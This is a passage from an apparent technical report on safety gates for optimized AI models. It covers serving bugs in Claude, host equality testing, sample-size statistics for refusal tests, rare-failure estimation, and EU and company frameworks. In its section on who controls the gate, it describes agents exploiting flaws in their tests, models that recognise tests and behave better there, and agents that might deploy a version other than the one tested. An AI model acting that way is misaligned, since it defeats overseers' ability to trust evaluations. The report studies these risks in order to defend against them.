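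A bug that drops the most likely token could harm refusals more than ordinary rounding error, which mostly changes close decisions. If a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 99 percent and the server drops that token, the answer has to begin with something else. The model might still refuse in the next few words, and Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company reported harm to the quality of answers, not to refusals.

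Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before such changes, checks some answers by hand, and releases the change to a small group first. These checks missed the damage. Another of the bugs would have been hard to detect with a benchmark at first, because it initially sent only 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. If the model normally got 80 percent of 1,000 test questions right, and every misrouted answer were wrong, its score would fall by only about 0.6 points, about half the standard error of 1.3 points.

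A routine load balancing change then made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

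Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the production servers, where a routing error would show up.

### Lost reasoning in Claude Code

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, this time without any fault in the model or its serving code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

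- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made them cheaper to resume. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn until April 10.
- On April 16, it told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more, and its text between tool calls to 25. A broader test later showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

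People designed the second change, but it resembles the changes that agents made to memory in the previous section. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug in this change got through reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

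InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although that explanation does not confirm every claim in the audit.

Such a bug could also make an agent less honest, because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may invent a plausible explanation when a user asks why it made a change. Anthropic reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but did not report measuring whether Claude's descriptions of its work became less accurate.

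### The same model from different hosts

Anyone can host an open model, so several companies may sell access to the same one with different serving code. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined whether these services matched the original model. The researchers tested 31 host-model pairs across nine hosts and four Llama models in the summer of 2024.

Their test compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the host and one from Meta's published weights. It counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token, then calculates:

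difference = (average match within the original's answers) + (average match within the host's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but an answer from the original model and one from a host match in only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected quantization and other known changes 77 percent of the time, and each check of a commercial host cost less than a dollar.

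Eleven of the 31 services differed from the original. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues used in their simulations, one or two would fail the test by chance. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. The test does not identify the cause, which could be quantization, a bug or something else, and a difference is not necessarily harmful. The simulations used Wikipedia passages as prompts, but a user can choose other prompts, so the same test could compare answers to harmful requests.

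Some developers now test the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi models, publishes test results for companies that serve them. In a November 2025 test, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls from Moonshot's own service and 1,703 from the host Fireworks, all in the correct format. Moonshot's faster version made 1,984, so Moonshot's two services differed by only 26 calls, while Fireworks made 255 fewer than the first. A test of format alone would have missed that the model called tools less often on Fireworks.

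The software a host uses can also change how a model behaves. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 using vLLM, a free program for serving models. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 successful tool calls without a format error, but the first run on vLLM gave very different results. Moonshot has since added a long mathematics test to catch cache bugs and quantization damage that shorter tests miss. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before users arrive, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. These checks would help find a badly quantized model, but they could miss one that refuses fewer harmful requests while still using tools and solving mathematics problems correctly.

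*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, as sold by three unofficial resellers, with the official versions. Some harmfulness scores were slightly lower than the official ones, and others were nearly twice as high. But 11 of the 24 reseller models checked failed an identity test, so some resellers may have been selling a different model. The results therefore don't show how compression affects safety, but they are a reason to be cautious about safety tests run through a reseller.

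### What incident reports can and cannot show

The two postmortems show that a harmful change can pass a serious company's tests and reach users, and they explain how it happened. They can't show how often this happens, because a company publishes such a report only if somebody notices a problem, engineers trace the cause, and the company decides to disclose it.

Complaints are also a poor way to discover that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Programmers notice when a coding agent becomes forgetful, and people complain when a chatbot declines a harmless request. But someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to report a fault. A lack of public incidents is therefore much weaker evidence that refusals survived optimization than that coding ability did.

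A small trial release would not reliably reveal the problem either. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers, a trial with 10,000 answers would produce about one violation, or about two if a serving change doubled the rate.

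## The tests an optimized model should pass before use

A gate is a set of tests that an optimized version must pass before it replaces the current one. Faster serving code mainly needs a check that its numerical outputs match the old code's. Compression needs a prompt-by-prompt comparison with the original model, and retraining needs a full safety evaluation. Most gates need several hundred to a few thousand prompts, because 100 would usually miss a fall in the refusal rate from 98 to 96 percent. Under the EU's code of practice, whether a new version counts as being as safe as a tested one depends largely on capability scores, so a compressed model that refuses fewer harmful requests might still qualify.

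### Matching the test to the change

| Change | Main test | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels, caching or request routing | Numerical comparison with the old code, plus a short behavioral check | Automatic |
| Quantized or pruned weights, lower-precision cache | Paired behavioral comparison with the reference model | Automatic within preset limits |
| New notes, tools or standing instructions for an agent | Paired comparison of the whole agent on the same tasks | Automatic within preset limits |
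| Healing, fine-tuning, distillation or a successor model | Full safety evaluation | A person |

The category should depend on what the change can affect, whatever engineers call it. Storing the cache at lower precision belongs with compression, even though it looks like a serving change, because it eliminated many refusals in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Pruning followed by healing counts as retraining. If several changes go live together, the heaviest test should cover all of them combined.

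Every test should run on the exact version people will use, with the same weights file, cache format, serving software, chat format, standing instructions and classifiers around the model. Any one of these can change what the model refuses, so a test of the weights in one program is weak evidence of how they will behave in another.

### Numerical comparison for serving code

To compare two serving programs, an engineer gives both the same text, fixed in advance, and records the score of every possible next token at each position. If each program wrote its own answer, the answers would diverge after the first different token, and the later scores would no longer be comparable.

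The engineer should first compare the old program with itself at different batch sizes. *Lossless but Not Free* found that such changes can shift the raw scores by up to about 0.1. A shift of 0.1 in the gap between two tokens' scores raises a 50 percent probability to at most 52.5 percent and lowers a 99 percent probability to 98.9 percent at worst. New code that stays within this background variation is unlikely to change a firm refusal. The comparison should include both the average and largest differences, and cover every type of chip, a range of batch sizes, and both short and long prompts.

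Matching scores are not enough, because the bug that made Claude's servers drop the most likely token was in the next step, where the server chooses a token. Tests for serving code therefore also need to check that step, for example by drawing many tokens from known probabilities and comparing their frequencies with those probabilities. Sending a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts through the production servers can then catch faults that neither numerical test covers.

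### What a behavioral gate measures

- **Refusal and over-refusal.** The gate should report these separately, because a balanced score can stay the same while a model becomes much more permissive. The prompts should include blatant requests, disguised ones, and harmless ones that look dangerous.
- **Harmful content.** A judge should check whether the answers that are not refusals would help someone do harm or are just nonsense.
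- **Honesty.** The model should get questions it cannot answer, questions with false premises, and objections to its correct answers.
- **Agent conduct.** The agent should do tasks in which a shortcut would harm someone. Testers can then compare its report of what it did with a log of its actions.
- **Other languages.** The prompts should cover the languages that most users write in and a few with little training text.

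Kadadekar's screen for changes in the wording of refusals could supplement these measures but not replace them.

### How many prompts a gate needs

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The test therefore rules out a higher failure rate with 95 percent confidence. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so 3,000 trials would lower it to about 0.1 percent. Ruling out a rate above 8.6 in 100,000, OpenAI's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol's harassment violations, would take about 35,000 trials without a failure.

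These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and they assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the limit for 3,000 trials rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent.

Comparing two versions takes more prompts than many of the experiments on refusal used. Let *p*₁ be the reference model's refusal rate, *p*₂ the lower rate that the gate should detect, and *p̄* their average. If each version answers its own set of prompts, the number of prompts per version is:

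*n* = [1.645 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. With these values, the formula gives about 900 prompts per version for a fall from 98 to 96 percent and about 3,000 for a fall from 98 to 97 percent. With 100 prompts per version, a gate would detect the fall to 96 percent about one time in five.

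Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. Prompts that both versions refuse, or that both answer, have no effect on the difference between them. Only the changed decisions matter. If *d* is the share of decisions that changed and *δ* is the net fall in refusals, the formula becomes:

*n* = [1.645 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

For the same fall of 2 percentage points, this gives:

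| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 1.9% | 900 |
| 3.0% | 1.0% | 620 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 460 |

In the first row, the two versions' decisions are unrelated, so pairing has no advantage. In the last row, pairing halves the number of prompts. But compression can change many decisions in both directions. The 4-bit models that Li and colleagues tested lost 34 refusals and gained 46 across 600 decisions. With that much change, detecting a net fall of 2 points would take about 2,100 prompts even with pairing.

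### What counts as passing

If an optimized model passes whenever a test finds no statistically significant fall in refusals, smaller tests make passing easier because they rarely find significant differences. A safer rule would require evidence that the fall is smaller than a set limit.

Suppose a company lets the refusal rate fall by at most 2 percentage points, and a compressed model loses 9 refusals and gains 4 on 500 prompts, a net fall of 1 point. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 9 of the 13 changes would be losses 13 percent of the time, so the fall is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. But the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the fall is 2.2 points, which is over the limit. The model would pass a gate that rejects only significant falls, but fail one that requires the upper bound to be within the limit. With 8 refusals lost and 5 gained, the bound would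 be 1.8 points, and the model would pass both.

A gate with many measures also needs a rule for combining them. If it has 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, a good model will fail at least one 64 percent of the time. Reducing the rate to 0.25 percent per measure brings the overall rate to about 5 percent, but detecting a fall from 98 to 96 percent then takes about 1,900 unpaired prompts per version instead of 900. A company could instead repeat a failed measure on fresh prompts, as long as it sets the rule for repeats before seeing any results.

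### Several answers per prompt

Most safety tests take one answer to each prompt, which can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, always choosing the top-scoring token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

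| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A popular chatbot may receive many versions of the same request, even if few attackers will repeat one 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also looked equally safe when tested with one answer per prompt, but differed by 10 points after repeated sampling. Compression could cause a similar difference between two versions of one model, and a single-answer test would not detect it.

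However, collecting more answers per prompt is no substitute for testing more prompts, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 300 answers collected from 30 prompts, ten for each, give only about as much information as 55 independent answers.

### Stable averages and lost refusals

A model can become less safe on some prompts while its average safety stays the same. Suppose retraining lowers the loss by 0.1 on 900 safety examples and raises it by 0.9 on another 100. The average change is zero, but the model has become clearly worse on a tenth of the examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of examples that get worse. In their main experiments, they allowed the loss to exceed the reference model's by more than 0.1 on at most 5 percent of examples.

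This kind of limit is called a chance constraint. A count of bad examples is hard to use in training because it jumps from one whole number to the next, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a penalty that rises steadily. An example whose loss has not risen gets a penalty of 0, one at the threshold gets 1, and one whose loss has risen by 0.6 gets 6. The average penalty must stay at or below 0.05. Improvements elsewhere can't offset a regression, because no example gets a penalty below zero. If a training step would push the average toward the limit too quickly, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

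The researchers tested the method on training data in which half the examples were harmful. These are the results for Qwen3.5 4B, which they first trained on safe answers and then on school mathematics:

| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| After fine-tuning with the constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

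The constraint kept the harmful share almost unchanged but prevented most of the gain in mathematics. On an easier task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, the model lost less than 2 points of accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

In Qwen3.5 9B, the share of harmful answers stayed close to its level after safety training, but the worst answers were harder to control. The judge's harm score at the 90th percentile rose on all three tasks, for example from 0.78 to 0.84 on the positive-or-negative task, though these scores varied considerably between runs. The constraint applies to the probability of fixed safe answers, not to what the model writes by itself.

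A gate can apply the same idea without changing training, by limiting the share of prompts on which the new version refuses much less often than the reference model. Comparing two runs of the reference model shows how often a drop that large happens by chance.

The gate also needs an absolute limit, because an optimized model can match its reference model and still be unfit for use if the reference is itself unsafe. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 78.6 percent of the test prompts after its additional safety training, up from 55.3 percent before.

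### Estimating rare failures

Finding a harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts normally takes tens of thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration.

Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers to some request 20 percent of the time, and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. In 500 samples, it gives about 100 harmful answers. Each gets a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate for the original model is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights differ from answer to answer, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model close to the original, for example by using it only for the start of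 the answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method needs access to the model's activations and token probabilities, so the developer can use it but most customers of a closed model can't. It could underestimate the risk if the original model fails in ways that the altered one rarely does. Even an innocuous rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

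In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for variation between requests by estimating how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. The prediction assumes that −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the highest probability in a set, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.

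For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests typically gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻³, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻². Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 requests and 0.89 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then get a harmful answer about 13 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the worst of 1,000.

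Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test with freely written answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst probability would exceed one half.

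A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is too imprecise to detect a small change after compression, but a large increase in the forecast would be a good reason to test further. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. This may not hold when attackers adapt to a model, a case Jones and colleagues did not study.

### Repeated rounds and repeated attempts

An agent can optimize a model many times, and small losses add up. If each version only has to keep 99 percent of the previous version's refusals to pass, 50 rounds can leave 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, of the original refusals. A refusal rate of 98 percent would fall to 59 percent even though every version passed.

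The remedy is to compare every version with the same reference model. If no version were allowed to fall more than 2 percentage points below the reference, the same process would stop in the third round, ignoring sampling error. The company has to keep a working copy of the reference model and should replace it only with a version that has passed a full safety evaluation.

An agent can also get a bad candidate through the tests by chance, without cheating, if it submits enough of them. If each bad candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing and the agent submits 100, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent.

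Fresh tests help because luck on one set of prompts does not carry over to another. If each candidate that passes must also pass a second, independent test with the same 5 percent error rate, the chance that any of the 100 passes both falls to 22 percent. A third such test lowers it to about 1 percent. The final test should use prompts that were not used in earlier rounds, and the company should limit how often an agent can submit candidates. Fresh prompts don't correct a fault that all the tests share, such as a judge that mistakes polite harmful answers for refusals.

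### Who controls the gate

The agent that optimizes a model should not write, see or edit the tests. If it writes them, it may test only the behaviors it already tried to preserve. If it sees them, it can train the model to refuse those particular prompts without restoring refusal in general. If it can edit them, it can pass even more easily. Agents have already exploited flaws in the tests of their GPU code.

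The tests can run on a separate system that the agent can't read or change. The agent submits a version of the model and learns only whether it passed, perhaps with a general reason such as "over-refusal". The system records a digital fingerprint of the files it tested, and the production servers accept only files with that fingerprint, so the agent can't pass with one version and deploy another.

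The AI judge that scores the tests should also stay fixed. If a company compresses the judge and the model together, a change in the results could come from either. An agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own successor, because both may have the same blind spots.

A model that recognizes tests can make them less reliable, even without access to them beforehand. Suppose a model would give harmful answers to 5 percent of real requests, but it recognizes 60 percent of test prompts and refuses all of those. Its measured failure rate would be only 2 percent. Comparing the model before and after compression doesn't fully solve this, because compression may change how well it recognizes tests. If recognition dropped to 20 percent, the measured failure rate would double to 4 percent even though behavior in real use hadn't changed. If recognition improved, it could hide a real loss of safety.

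OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives testers two options when a model behaves differently under evaluation. They can find a method that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would do in real use. Prompts from past conversations, like those OpenAI used to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, may be harder for a model to recognize as a test than a public benchmark is.

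A person should approve:

- any version that an agent has retrained, including its own successor
- any change to the tests, the judge, the limits or the reference model
- any exception for a version that failed
- any new tool or permission that lets an agent do something it couldn't do before

A person's approval means little if they see only a summary written by the agent that made the change. A reviewer can read the 13 changed decisions from the 500-prompt example in a few minutes and learn more from them than from the net fall of 1 point.

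### The case against heavy gates

Extensive testing can delay useful changes, including ones that make a model safer. If a new version fixes a jailbreak, users keep the vulnerable version until testing ends. Returning to an earlier version that passed the tests should therefore not require retesting, and an urgent fix could go to a small share of users while the longer tests run.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are bad, and the gate rejects 80 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones. It will reject 40 bad candidates and about 48 good ones. Engineers who learn that more than half of the alarms are false may start to ignore them, or describe a retrained model as a serving change to get a lighter test.

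Computing cost is a weaker objection to ordinary behavioral tests. A test with 2,500 prompts and ten 500-token answers to each would produce 12.5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, generating them would cost $125, excluding the cost of judging the answers. Long agent tasks and human review cost far more.

Continuous monitoring can also use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring system at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. If that overhead applied to all of a company's serving, it would reduce a 20 percent compute saving to 4 percent. A gate runs once per change, so the compute it uses doesn't grow with the number of requests.

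A report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, warns that badly designed legal requirements could backfire. It found that policymakers have little reliable information about how far AI companies have automated their research, and it recommends more transparency and targeted reporting.

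Matching the tests to the type of change answers most of these objections. A new kernel can go live after automatic tests that take minutes or hours. A quantized model can start with 500 paired prompts and get a larger test only if the result is unclear, provided the rules for the second test account for the first. Only retraining and giving an agent new powers would always require human review. Changes could still be misclassified, so neither the agent nor the team that wants the change should choose its category.

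### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so most people who upload compressed copies of open models are probably outside its scope.

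Under the code, a company must update its risk report when it has reason to believe that its case for a model's safety no longer holds. The European Commission's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from more post-training, new tools or extra computing power at run time. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must finish a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The examples don't mention compression, which would require an update only if it changed the model materially or otherwise undermined the case for its safety. A company might need to compare the model's behavior before and after compression to find out.

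The code also has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
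3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Compressed models will usually meet the second condition, because compression rarely improves capabilities. The third covers refusals, but it depends on what the company knows or could foresee, and a company that never compared refusals might not know of any loss. However, the code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and companies could reasonably foresee the problem, since there is evidence that some models lose refusals when compressed to 4 bits even though their general scores hold steady. An explicit requirement to compare refusals would reduce disputes over what a company could have foreseen.

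A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators. It may also be able to serve as the reference for a later model once it has completed the full assessment and the company has reported it to the EU's AI Office. The conditions don't seem to prevent a long chain of models, each compared with the one before it, so small losses could add up as they do over 50 rounds of optimization.

The code sets stricter requirements for full evaluations. Companies must test whether safeguards withstand attacks, and they must reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code lists adequate sample sizes, statistical power and repeated runs among the signs of a sound evaluation, and it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. A company that changed its serving software every week could not spend that long on each version, but the code also allows lighter automatic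 tests at points the company chooses in advance.

The code requires companies to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model could pass all the required assessments even if it guesses instead of admitting ignorance, or refuses too many harmless requests.

### Company frameworks and the proposed wait

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its thresholds on what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Neither threshold measures whether an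 optimized model still refuses harmful requests or reports its work honestly.

Before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, the framework also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. This matters for self-optimization because an agent that rewrites serving code or trains its successor can do harm before any customer uses the result.

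In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It plans to extend the framework to combine these safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the safeguards for internal deployment. These measures could catch an agent that behaves badly while it optimizes a model, but developers would still need to compare the resulting model with the old one to find out whether it has lost refusals.

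In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. According to Anthropic, the trust must also approve the reviewers. This makes the reviews more independent, but they are useful for optimized models only if the risk reports cover those models. The policy can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

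Google DeepMind has a comparable Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2025. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists it alongside the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The table lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The gap is notable because people often compress and retrain DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models.

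Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a further rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait would leave time for the EU code's 20 business days of evaluation and for repeating tests that gave unclear results. But it would probably not apply to a 4-bit copy of an existing model or an agent that has just rewritten its own tools, because neither is much stronger than the original.
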